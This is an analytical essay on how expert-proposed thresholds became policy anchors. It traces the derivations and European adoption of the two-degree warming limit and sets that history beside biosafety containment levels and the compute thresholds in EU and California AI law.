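# Early expert-set thresholds as policy anchors: the two-degree climate target, biosafety levels and AI compute limits

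## What a policy threshold is, and three that experts proposed early

A policy threshold is a value of some measured quantity at which a rule, duty or judgement changes. For example, drivers face a legal limit on blood alcohol, and companies must register for sales tax once their annual turnover reaches a set amount. Thresholds turn a vague aim, such as preventing dangerous warming, into something officials can measure. Some rest on long study, but others began when a small group of experts proposed a round number, or a short scale of steps, before there was enough evidence to favour it over the alternatives. Governments later wrote these proposals into treaties, safety rules or statutes.

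Three such cases are the target of keeping global warming below two degrees Celsius, the four biosafety levels for laboratories, and the amounts of computation at which AI laws begin to apply to a model. Those amounts are 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California.

The people behind these numbers often claimed little for them. Histories of the two-degree target usually start with the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who in *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975) called his proposed standards "rough guesses" and his way of setting them "deeply unsatisfactory". He was proposing a ceiling on carbon dioxide at double its original concentration, and two degrees was only part of his reasoning. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the 10^26 line into American policy, but the clause that set it gives no reason for the figure (Federal Register, 2023). European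 legislators called their figure of 10^25 an "initial threshold" in the AI Act's preamble, which explains why computation is a usable measure of what a model can do but not why they chose that figure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 111*). Governments now negotiate over the temperature figure, and companies have legal duties because of the computing figures.

### Thresholds found and thresholds chosen

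Water freezes at 0 °C at ordinary pressure because of its physical properties, whereas a speed limit is a threshold that people choose. The danger of driving rises with every extra kilometre per hour, and driving at 50 km/h is only slightly more dangerous than driving at 49. Engineers can plot how deaths increase with speed, but someone still has to decide how much danger to accept in exchange for quicker journeys.

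Maria Ivanova, a scholar of global governance, compares the two-degree target to a speed limit in MIT's *Why did the IPCC choose 2° C as the goal*, an explainer for general readers. According to the explainer, 1.5 degrees of warming does real harm, 2 degrees does more, and 2.5 does more still, with no sudden jump in harm at any of them. Nordhaus recognized the difficulty of setting such a limit in 1975, when he wrote that, except in extreme cases, nobody can determine a standard in isolation from society's preferences and the available technology.

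An AI model's prediction errors also change fairly smoothly with the computation used to train it, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, a five-hundredth of the European figure. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides steady improvement until answers are exactly right. Even if the jumps are real, they come at different points for different tasks and models, so they do not give legislatures a single threshold to adopt.

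These curves may still turn sharply at some point. In 1990 a team at the Stockholm Environment Institute recommended a limit of two degrees. According to Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, the team also warned that warming beyond one degree might bring rapid and unpredictable changes. A chosen threshold can therefore be above or below a natural one without anyone knowing by how much.

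Laboratory organisms differ in how easily they spread, how ill they make people and whether a treatment exists, so they do not fall on a single scale. People also decided to sort laboratory work into four groups rather than three or six.

### Limits, triggers and tiers

A limit is a threshold that nobody is supposed to cross. Two degrees of warming is a limit because a government cannot make three degrees acceptable by filing a report.

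A trigger is a threshold that people may cross, but that brings duties when they do. California's 10^26 line is a trigger because the statute allows models above it but regulates their developers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, large developers above the line must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and release transparency reports, and the state must set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using such a line as an easy first filter to identify models worth a closer look.

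A tier is one step on a short ordered scale, and each step requires its own precautions. Biosafety levels 1 to 4 are tiers. A laboratory may work at the highest level if it has the building, equipment and procedures for it.

These categories describe the rule, not the quantity it uses, so computation could serve as a limit as well as a trigger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions proposals to forbid nearly all training above some high ceiling. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

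The consequences of setting a threshold at the wrong number depend on the kind of rule. A trigger that is too low creates needless paperwork for developers of harmless models, while one that is too high leaves dangerous models uninspected. A mistaken limit can have far worse consequences, because it either permits the harm itself or prohibits safe activity.

### Two degrees of warming

Scientists usually measure warming from the pre-industrial baseline, the average temperature between 1850 and 1900, mainly because enough measurements survive from those years. MIT puts that average at about 13.7 °C, so the two-degree limit corresponds to a global average of roughly 15.7 °C. The choice of baseline changes how much warming a limit allows. Nordhaus wrote of temperatures 2 or 3 degrees above the average of his own day, so his figures exclude any warming that had already happened by 1975, which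 today's limit includes.

Nordhaus proposed a two-degree limit in 1975, as did the Stockholm team in 1990, and the European Union adopted it as its goal in 1996. The Cancun Agreements put the figure into an international accord in 2010, and the Paris Agreement included it in 2015, adding 1.5 degrees as the more desirable aim. Nearly every government has agreed to make a national plan to cut emissions, and these plans are now measured against the two-degree limit.

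### Four levels of containment

In 1976 Donald Fredrickson, director of the US National Institutes of Health, released guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Containment means the practices, equipment and building features that keep organisms inside a laboratory. According to the National Library of Medicine, a P1 laboratory had standard equipment and no special containment technology. A P4 laboratory was purpose-built for work with potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, and its researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits with their own air supply.

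The four-step form is still used in biosafety levels 1 to 4. Laboratories in many countries use these levels to match their precautions to the organisms they handle, whether or not the work involves gene splicing. Each level is a set of protections, and someone has to judge which set a given experiment needs, because the level can't be measured the way a temperature or a count of operations can.

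### 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one of these calculations, and training compute is the total number used to train the model. This total is easily confused with operations per second, which engineers use to rate a chip's speed.

The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation every second, nonstop, they would need about 400 million years to get there. Executive Order 14110 also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the European threshold of 10^25 in 28 hours and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. The larger figure is roughly five times what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model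 of 2023. Companies training at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a statement of support printed in the California Legislature's analysis of the state's bill.

By December 2026, some leading AI models were above the 10^26 threshold and others were not. The former White House adviser David Sacks associated the leading models with about 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The AI company Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year used no more than 10^26, including the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

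That last detail matters because a count of operations, like a temperature rise, depends on where measurement starts and stops. Published estimates often cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied body of data. The European law also counts the computation used for fine-tuning and synthetic data. California's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

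Some scholars and AI companies wanted the threshold set at the level of the largest existing models, roughly 10^25 operations. Others suggested 10^26 or 10^27, which was above anything yet deployed. President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first government measure to contain such a threshold, and President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The European threshold remains in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. California enacted its 10^26 threshold in September 2025, but most of the obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on the most capable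 models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Policy anchors and the experts behind them

A policy anchor is a number that later proposals, laws and negotiations start from, whether or not the reasoning and evidence behind it still hold. The 10^26 compute threshold looks like one. It appeared in the federal order of 2023, then in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then in a law that California passed when the federal order was no longer in force. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so.

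Some new rules don't start from the earlier number. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409, a 2026 federal order, calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to determine which models it covers. An anchor can influence one legislature but have little effect on another part of the same country's government.

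Policy thresholds often come from what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge and beliefs give it influence over policy. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) wrote that members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy project. Governments turn to these networks when a problem is technical and its outcome uncertain. One service Haas credited to them is "identifying salient points for negotiation", which fairly describes proposing a threshold. He also argued that experts may shape the form of a policy, but that how far governments follow them still depends strongly on the distribution of power among states.

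The concept fits some of the three cases better than others. Nordhaus was nearly alone in 1975, since he knew of no earlier attempt to suggest a reasonable standard for carbon dioxide. The advocates of compute thresholds look more like a community, because they share the causal belief that more training compute produces more capable and potentially more dangerous models.

### What the evidence has to settle

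The claim that early expert numbers shaped later policy depends on three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

To judge whether a threshold's derivation was weak, a better test than an author's modesty or a statute's lack of explanation is whether the evidence of the time would have supported a different value equally well. Careful people apologise for good estimates too, and the reasoning behind a statute may be in unpublished files. Nordhaus gave some help with this test by running his model with a ceiling of doubled carbon dioxide, and also with increases of 50 and 200 per cent, to see how much the answer depended on the ceiling.

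A threshold can appear in a legal text, carry a penalty, or change what people do, and one of these can happen without the others. California's law has civil penalties. The Paris Agreement is binding, but Ivanova observes that no global police force or court punishes a country that breaks its promise. She still credits the agreement and its goals with changes in energy policy and company behaviour.

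The early proposal may not have caused governments to adopt the figure, even though it came first. Negotiators may have needed a focal point, an option that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so, and another round number might have served just as well. Later research might also have led governments to the same figure without the early proposal. Numbers that were proposed and then forgotten are useful evidence here. No climate treaty adopted Nordhaus's doubling of carbon dioxide as its limit, and the Stockholm team considered measures based on sea level and carbon dioxide concentration that never gained the standing of two degrees.

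The later research is awkward evidence because some of it was done in response to the number. According to Ivanova, political attention to two degrees led scientists to study it. When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took up 1.5 degrees, it found no peer-reviewed literature on that goal, and researchers then wrote some.

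## Derivation: how the two-degree figure was reached

Between 1975 and 1995, three sets of experts arrived at a limit of about two degrees. Nordhaus began with the range of temperatures the planet had already experienced. An advisory group working for United Nations bodies began with forests, coasts and coral reefs. A German government council then used past temperatures again and calculated its limit to a tenth of a degree. Their agreement seems to support the number, but how strongly depends on how each derived it and which of them had read the others' work.

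### Nordhaus and the natural range

Nordhaus wrote his 1975 working paper for internal discussion at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna. The *American Economic Review* printed it 44 years later. The paper was about an energy model. Nordhaus wanted to know how the cheapest mix of fuels would change if carbon dioxide had a ceiling, so he needed a figure for that ceiling.

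Carbon dioxide does not poison people until it reaches about 20,000 parts per million, and the air in 1975 contained about 330, so Nordhaus reasoned that any harm would have to come through the climate. He thought it reasonable, as a first approximation, to keep the climate well within its normal long-term range. Temperatures varied by about 5 °C between climatic regimes, and the world was already at the warm end, so a rise of more than "2 or 3" degrees would make it warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years.

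He then used climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to turn his temperature range into a limit on the gas. Studies of the time put the sensitivity between 0.6 and 2.4 °C. A doubling would probably keep the world inside his temperature range, so he set the limit there. He thought the risk tolerable partly because the concentration would eventually fall to about a quarter of its peak once people stopped burning fossil fuels, and partly because they could remove the gas from the air if he had underestimated its effects.

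Nordhaus named both two and three degrees in the same sentence and gave no reason to prefer either. The step from temperature to carbon dioxide is even less precise. If each doubling of the concentration adds 2.4 °C, warming reaches two degrees at about 1.8 times the original concentration. If each doubling adds 0.6 °C, it takes about ten times. Nordhaus also wrote that a doubling would probably change the climate no more than the random variations of the last few thousand years had. But he put the normal variation within a stable climate at about one degree either way, and the top of his own range for a doubling was more than twice that.

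In his model, the choice of ceiling did not affect emissions until the end of the twentieth century, but it made a large difference later. For the 25 years centred on 2020, the model allowed 29.9 billion tons of carbon a year if concentrations could double, but only 10 billion if they could rise by half. A ceiling of three times the original concentration hardly constrained emissions in that period.

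Later versions of the argument kept the two-degree figure but changed its justification. According to *Two degrees* (2014), a history of the target by the climate news site Carbon Brief, the remark about "2 or 3" degrees was a tangential point in two papers Nordhaus wrote in the 1970s, including the 1977 paper in which he projected global temperature. By 1979 he had dropped the three. Oppenheimer and Petsonk, in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a history of the climate convention's central aim, report that he now set the limit of "normal" at two degrees because that was thought to match the warmest sustained temperature of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. The limit hardly changed, although the period used for comparison had shrunk from several hundred thousand years to about ten thousand.

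In 1979 he repeated that he was not certain he had correctly judged even the direction of the desired change in carbon dioxide. The gas speeds up photosynthesis, and in 1975 he had expected that to help farmers fairly soon, so he could not rule out that some increase would do more good than harm. Tschakert (2015) describes his two-degree figure as a heuristic and not a policy prescription, which fits the 1975 text well.

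### The Rotterdam workshop and its two limits

The next derivation, which did not draw on ice ages, began with a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria. Scientists there agreed that greenhouse gases needed a policy response. The meeting's sponsors, two United Nations agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions, set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases to continue the work.

The group first proposed limiting only the rate of warming. Its experts reasoned that nature and society both cope better with slow change than with fast, and that nature can adapt much less than society. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, they proposed a maximum of 0.1 °C per decade, based on how they expected forests to respond to warming and coastlines to rising seas. The group added a limit on total warming of one or two degrees after considering a wider set of effects, including damage to coral reefs.

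At 0.1 °C per decade, warming would take two hundred years to reach two degrees, so for twenty-first-century planning the limit on the rate of warming was much stricter than the limit on total warming.

The total limits appeared in *Targets and indicators of climatic change*, a Stockholm Environment Institute report edited by Rijsberman and Swart (1990). Contributors took their drafts to a workshop in Rotterdam from 25 to 27 April 1990, where they and some outside reviewers agreed on targets and wrote the executive summary. They revised the chapters afterwards. The limits therefore came from three days of discussion of the draft evidence, and the institute calls the result a "consensus".

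The team warned of unpredictable changes above one degree and set two degrees as the limit for avoiding the worst effects. Carbon Brief points out that nothing in the report makes two degrees a safe limit. Tschakert dates a "traffic light" approach to climate risk to the following year, and the two limits can be mapped onto it, with green below one degree, amber between one and two, and red above two. A world at 1.9 degrees would then be well into amber, whereas a single two-degree limit would not distinguish it from a world at 0.5 degrees.

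The contributors knew their evidence was thin. They described the estimates of the time as simple extrapolations from linear models of a system full of surprises, and they thought this made the risks greater. They set the targets anyway and treated uncertainty as a reason to review and adjust them periodically. That is a sensible way to use a rough number, provided the reviews take place.

As with a speed limit, the evidence alone could not settle the choice between one and two.

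### The German council's sum

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government, adopted its statement on 17 February 1995, weeks before Berlin hosted the first conference of the countries that had joined the climate convention. Most studies started with emissions and calculated the resulting warming. The council worked in reverse, first deciding what people and nature could tolerate and then calculating which emissions would stay within those limits. WBGU's *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995) describes this as a thought experiment.

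It started from two principles, the preservation of Creation and the avoidance of unreasonable costs. The temperature ceiling comes from the first. The council held that people should not push the global average outside the range of the recent geological past, because that range had shaped humanity and the living world together. The coldest point was the last ice age, the Würm, at 10.4 °C. The warmest was the Eem, the warm period before it, at 16.1 °C. The council widened the range by half a degree at each end and compared the top with the present average of 15.3 °C:

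16.1 + 0.5 = 16.6 °C, the highest tolerable temperature

16.6 − 15.3 = 1.3 °C, the warming still available in 1995

The subtraction is correct, but its result, 1.3 °C, is warming measured from 1995. The two-degree figure also includes the warming between the nineteenth century and 1995, which was about 0.7 °C according to modern records, for a total of 2.0 °C. If the earlier warming were 0.5 °C, the total would be 1.8 °C, which still rounds to two.

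The half degree matters much more than the rounding.

| Margin above the Eem | Ceiling | Room left in 1995 | Limit above pre-industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 °C | 0.8 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 0.5 °C (the council's choice) | 16.6 °C | 1.3 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1.0 °C | 17.1 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.5 °C |

The council's data would put the limit at 1.5 degrees, the figure that small island states later fought for, if no margin were added, and at 2.5 degrees with a one-degree margin. The council used a margin of half a degree, a quarter of the two-degree limit, and offered no calculation for its size.

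WBGU added half a degree to the warmest known temperature, which was a concession to emitters. A safety margin would have lowered the limit, as when an engineer who knows that a bridge fails at 20 tonnes posts a limit of 15. WBGU said openly that it drew all its boundaries generously so that nobody could accuse it of exaggerating the cuts required, and it described the resulting cuts as a minimum.

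The council put the average temperature of the mid-1990s at 15.3 °C, but MIT's pre-industrial average of 13.7 °C plus 0.7 degrees of warming gives only 14.4 °C. If the council's Eem figure of 16.1 °C is also 0.9 degrees too high, the errors cancel in the subtraction. If it came from a separate reconstruction and was correct, the ceiling would be 2.9 degrees above pre-industrial. The council gave no source beside the 15.3 °C or the 16.1 °C, so readers cannot tell which case applies. Both extremes were also smoothed values, which leave out short spells of greater warmth or cold.

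### The speed limit that came with it

The council derived a limit on the rate of warming from its second principle. Economists thought that climate costs of 3 to 5 per cent of the world's annual output, sustained over decades, would seriously disrupt society, and the council set 5 per cent as the maximum. For comparison, it noted that western Germany was then transferring about 5 per cent of national output to the east each year.

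Most studies estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide, with warming of about 0.2 °C per decade, would cost 1 to 2 per cent of world output. They left out droughts, floods and storms, and the way climate change might worsen other environmental problems. The council judged that including these could raise the cost of warming at 0.2 °C per decade to the full 5 per cent, two and a half to five times the published estimates. It described this adjustment with the English phrase "educated guess".

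Costs in the model grow with the square of the rate of warming, so halving the rate to 0.1 °C per decade cuts them to 1.25 per cent. The permitted rate falls within one degree of the ceiling, because the council assumed that living things and societies adapt less well as they approach the limit. In that range, it is 0.2 multiplied by the square root of the degrees remaining. It is 0.14 °C per decade half a degree below the ceiling and zero at the ceiling.

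At the fastest warming these rules permit, the world would take about 115 years to reach 16.6 °C, in roughly 2110. Yet the council calculated that if emissions kept growing on their 1995 trend, the climate would reach the edge of the tolerable zone in less than 30 years. The limit reached that early must be the one on the rate of warming. The temperature ceiling became famous, but the urgency in the council's results came from the rate limit, which rested on weaker evidence.

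The council also defended the rate without relying on the economics. Ecosystems were thought to have trouble adapting to warming of more than 0.1 °C per decade, and the council doubled that figure, again to be generous.

### Does past range imply safety?

Both Nordhaus and the council assumed that a temperature is acceptable if the planet has experienced it before and unacceptable otherwise. The council's window extends down to 9.9 °C, which is colder than the last ice age and 5.4 degrees below the 1995 average. If past range were the only criterion, a slow return to an ice age would be tolerable. The council did not want ice sheets over northern Europe, so past range cannot fully explain what makes a temperature safe.

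The warm end has a similar difficulty. Geologists think the sea was several metres higher in the Eem than it is now, but people then had no ports or river-delta cities to lose. The human species survived the Eem, but that is a much lower standard than most governments would set for themselves.

The premise is more persuasive as a rule for handling ignorance. There is some evidence about how forests, ice and oceans behave inside the old range, and much less about how they behave outside it. A cautious person may reasonably want to stay where the evidence is. But then the limit marks where the evidence becomes scarce, and the danger may begin earlier or later.

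The premise also doesn't determine a single number. Nordhaus used several hundred thousand years and later the Holocene, while the council used a single cycle of ice age and warm period. The same record would also support other rules. The last ice age was about 5 °C colder than the climate that followed it, so a rule could require the world to stay closer to its recent climate than to one 5 °C warmer, which would limit warming to 2.5 degrees. That rule would be no more arbitrary than the council's.

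### What a global average hides

Warming varies by region. Nordhaus reported in 1975 that high latitudes were expected to warm about five times as much as the world as a whole, and he named the floating Arctic ice as the most sensitive point in the short run. He cited the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who predicted that the summer ice would vanish within four years if Arctic summers became 4 °C warmer. If the factor of five held in summer, a global rise of 0.8 °C would be enough. Both numbers were early estimates, and the factor of five was too high, but on the evidence Nordhaus had, the change he considered most abrupt could come well before two degrees.

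The council used temperature alone because the best models of the day could not predict rainfall or wind reliably. It acknowledged that a cost averaging 5 per cent worldwide would fall far more heavily on some countries, such as Bangladesh and the island states, but its ceiling is the same for them as for everyone else. Knutti later asked, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, whether global mean temperature is a meaningful quantity to aim at.

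### Schellnhuber's account

People often call the physicist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber the father of the two-degree target. He is one of eleven people credited in the English edition of the 1995 statement, *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2 reduction targets and implementation strategies* (Breese, Hempel and colleagues, 1995).

In 2010 he told *Der Spiegel* that two degrees was a political goal with nothing magical about it. He said the world would not be safe just below that level or end just above it. He described the reasoning as a rule of thumb. The global average temperature had never been more than two degrees above its pre-industrial level in the last 130,000 years, and it seemed wise to stay within the range human beings had experienced.

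This account is simpler than the council's 1995 calculation, which put the Eem at about 1.5 degrees above pre-industrial and added a margin of about half a degree to reach two. In the later account, past temperatures reached two degrees, so no margin is needed. He was speaking to journalists fifteen years later, so the difference may mean little. But his version makes the two-degree figure look like a finding from the geological record, when about a quarter of it was a margin the council chose.

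### Three derivations or one?

The three groups did not work independently, so their agreement on two degrees counts for less than it would if they had.

The German council made the same argument as Nordhaus, with better data. Both argued that the climate should stay within its natural range, and both found that it was already close to the top of that range. The council knew his work, since it cited a 1994 volume he co-edited for the cost of a doubling of carbon dioxide. This does not prove that it took the two-degree figure from him, and it used its own temperature figures to derive the limit.

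The Rotterdam group started from a different premise, and its report is the best candidate for independent support, but its figures overlap with the German ones. The council took the rate of 0.1 °C per decade, which it doubled, from a commission of the German parliament, and the advisory group had proposed the same rate in 1988. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, an earlier parliamentary commission had called in 1989 for an 80 per cent cut in fossil-fuel use by 2050 to avoid a warming of one to two degrees. That range was therefore circulating in Germany before the council did its calculations.

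Historians disagree about the source of the two-degree figure. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces it to a marginal remark in an early paper, which Carbon Brief identifies as Nordhaus's. The Stockholm institute calls its own 1990 report the key source, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. *2°C* (Cointe, Ravon and Guérin, 2011) finds no clear origin, but suggests that the figure may have come from work on climate sensitivity, which scientists had been estimating since the time of the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius.

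That suggestion deserves some weight. Climate modellers use a doubling of carbon dioxide as their standard experiment because it is a convenient multiple, and Tschakert notes that in the 1960s and 1970s it was thought to produce roughly two degrees of warming. In 1981 the White House Council on Environmental Quality examined the same three ceilings that Nordhaus had tested, all of which Arrhenius had considered in the nineteenth century. An expert looking for a plausible limit would have repeatedly seen doubling and two degrees mentioned together. Separate groups could therefore have reached the same figure independently, and their agreement would then reflect the habit of modelling a doubling as much as the danger of two degrees of warming.

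These sources agree less closely than they seem to. Nordhaus's figure is somewhat above two degrees when measured from today's baseline. The Rotterdam group offered one degree as well as two. The council's method gives anything from 1.5 to 2.5 degrees with other margins that the council could have defended just as easily. The evidence available in 1995 supported a target of 1.5 or 2.5 degrees about as well as it supported two.

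## Anchoring: how two degrees came to bind governments

Twenty years after the German council's calculation, nearly every government had agreed to a treaty containing the two-degree figure, though the declarations leading up to it included little argument for choosing two degrees over nearby figures. A common explanation is that the early number "anchored" later decisions. The word can mean at least four different things, each of which would leave different evidence in the historical record.

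### Four processes called anchoring

In psychology, anchoring is an error of individual judgement. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 per cent among people whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

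A 55-point gap between the wheel numbers produced a 20-point gap between the estimates, so the estimates moved only part of the way toward the wheel. If this bias explains the two-degree limit, officials who had heard the figure would have placed the threshold for dangerous warming too close to it, and would have adjusted too little when the evidence changed. But their own figures should still have scattered around two, with some perhaps at 1.7 and others at 2.4, rather than all being the same.

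In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, which was their focal point, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling thought bargainers behave similarly, because someone defending an arbitrary line can always ask where else to draw it, and a side that retreats from a conspicuous number has trouble showing where it will stop.

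If a number is a focal point, parties should settle on exactly that number even if each would have preferred another. Its rivals should also be round or already famous numbers. An equally conspicuous number could have served just as well.

Cointe and colleagues put more weight on the target's vagueness. They call two degrees a "boundary object", a term from sociology for something that different groups can use together while each means something different by it. A climate modeller may see two degrees as the result of a calculation, an ecologist as the most warming that many land ecosystems can tolerate, and a minister as a way to show ambition. If vagueness mattered, people should keep the number by reinterpreting it when the science changes, and abandon more exact numbers. Governments that disagree about what to do should still be able to sign up to the target.

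The remaining process is incorporation, in which the drafters of one official text copy wording from another. Negotiators like wording that their governments have already accepted, since reopening it takes time and may force them to concede something else. Texts written this way should contain familiar phrases, references to earlier texts and little new argument. They should also repeat the original sentence in full, including any mistakes.

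### A sentence with two numbers

The European Union's environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996 to settle their position for climate talks in Geneva the following month. Their conclusions, which the European Environment Agency's *Climate Change* reproduced later that year, stated that the Council "believes that global average temperatures should not exceed 2 degrees" above the pre-industrial level. The ministers concluded from this that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should guide efforts to limit emissions worldwide.

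The two-degree figure seems to have caused little argument. The Brussels newspaper European Voice (1996) reported that ministers discussed emission cuts for hours and backed "significant overall reductions" after 2000, but set no targets. It did not mention two degrees. Neither did John Gummer, the British environment secretary, when he listed the meeting's results for Parliament two weeks later (Hansard, 1996). Angela Merkel was then Germany's environment minister, and her government's advisers at the WBGU had published their two-degree calculation the year before. Germany could therefore plausibly have proposed the figure, but these accounts do not show who did.

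In Geneva, the Irish minister Brendan Howlin, speaking for the Union, called for concentrations below 550 ppm to guide global efforts, according to *Highlights of FCCC COP-2* (1996), a daily summary of the talks. The summary of his speech includes no temperature, and an observer at the time might well have expected 550 ppm to be the number that lasted. Robert Hill, the Australian minister, thought it premature to name any level of greenhouse gases as dangerous.

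The two numbers did not fit together well. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds about the same amount of warming, which is the climate sensitivity. The warming from any concentration is therefore the sensitivity multiplied by the number of doublings:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

The 280 is the Agency's figure for the pre-industrial concentration in ppm. A concentration of 550 ppm is 1.96 times that, or 0.974 of a doubling. With a sensitivity of 3 degrees per doubling, the eventual warming is 3 × 0.974, or 2.9 degrees.

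| Climate sensitivity | Eventual warming at 550 ppm | Concentration that gives 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 706 ppm |
| 2.0 °C | 1.9 °C | 560 ppm |
| 2.5 °C | 2.4 °C | 488 ppm |
| 3.0 °C | 2.9 °C | 444 ppm |
| 4.5 °C | 4.4 °C | 381 ppm |

The two figures are consistent only if climate sensitivity is close to 2 degrees. Cointe and colleagues give the range in the literature as 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, with best guesses between 2.5 and 3, so the ministers' inference relied on a value towards the low end of what scientists thought likely. The pairing more probably came from the old association between doubled carbon dioxide and two degrees of warming, since 550 ppm is almost exactly twice the pre-industrial concentration.

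Two details make the mismatch smaller. The ministers wrote "lower than 550 ppm", which allows for 444 ppm. The Agency also took the temperature limit to apply in 2100, when the oceans would still be absorbing heat and the full warming from a given concentration would not yet have occurred. But the 550 ppm figure covered only carbon dioxide. Methane, nitrous oxide and other gases would add to the warming, as the ministers recognised when they called for stabilising those gases too.

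### Europe repeats one number and drops the other

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries but no temperature goal. For several years, negotiators concentrated on putting the protocol into effect. The two numbers kept appearing in official and scientific documents, which increasingly cited each other.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported in 2001 that modellers had been using 550 ppm as a benchmark, and suggested this might be because politicians often cited it. The IPCC described two degrees as a limit the European Union had adopted. The European Commission's *Winning the Battle Against Global Climate Change* (2005) then stated that ministers had adopted two degrees in 1996 on the basis of the IPCC's 1995 report. But that report gave the figure as a forecast. Its mid-range scenarios led to about two degrees of warming between 1990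 and 2100, or about 2.5 degrees above pre-industrial levels.

Both numbers also entered European law in 2002, when the Union enacted its ten-year environmental programme, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1600/2002/EC* (2002). Jol's *Climate Change, a priority area in EU environmental policy making (6EAP)* (2003) summarised the programme's long-term objective as a maximum of two degrees of warming "and/or" 550 ppm of carbon dioxide. The decision remained in force until July 2012.

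In February 2005, the Commission quoted the part of the 1996 sentence about temperature and left out the part about concentration. It then reported recent research on 550 ppm, a figure that now included all greenhouse gases, converted to their carbon dioxide equivalent. Even under this stricter definition, 550 ppm gave at most a one-in-six chance of staying within two degrees. At 650 ppm, the chance was one in sixteen.

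In 2001 the IPCC treated 550 ppm of all greenhouse gases combined as roughly equal to 450 ppm of carbon dioxide alone. By the same rough conversion, the 1996 concentration of 550 ppm of carbon dioxide alone would be about 650 ppm of all greenhouse gases. A government that aimed for it would therefore have had about one chance in sixteen of meeting the 1996 temperature limit.

On 10 March 2005 the EU's environment ministers agreed that industrialised countries should cut emissions by 15 to 30 per cent by 2020 and by 60 to 80 per cent by 2050. The Luxembourg Presidency of the EU (2005) announced that the decision "obliges" those countries to make the cuts, but the ministers had no power to impose that obligation.

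The heads of government met less than two weeks later. In the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2005), they confirmed the two-degree limit but specified no greenhouse gas concentration. They said only that the emissions cuts for 2020 "should be considered", subject to further work on costs, and they dropped the figures for 2050. Cronin (2005) reported that this was the first time the leaders had endorsed the temperature goal, and that Germany, Austria and Italy had opposed the 2050 targets for economic reasons. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, supported a cut of 80 per cent by 2050, but its chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, would not commit to it.

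Nobody in these accounts objected to two degrees. The leaders began to resist when the target was converted into tonnes of emissions and dates, as one would expect if they had found it acceptable because it was vague.

Two months later, British officials speaking for the Union told a United Nations seminar that warming of two degrees or more would be severe enough to count as dangerous, according to the UNFCCC's *The Climate Change Challenge* (2005). Members of the 1992 climate convention had promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but had never defined the word, and Europe was now offering its own limit as the definition.

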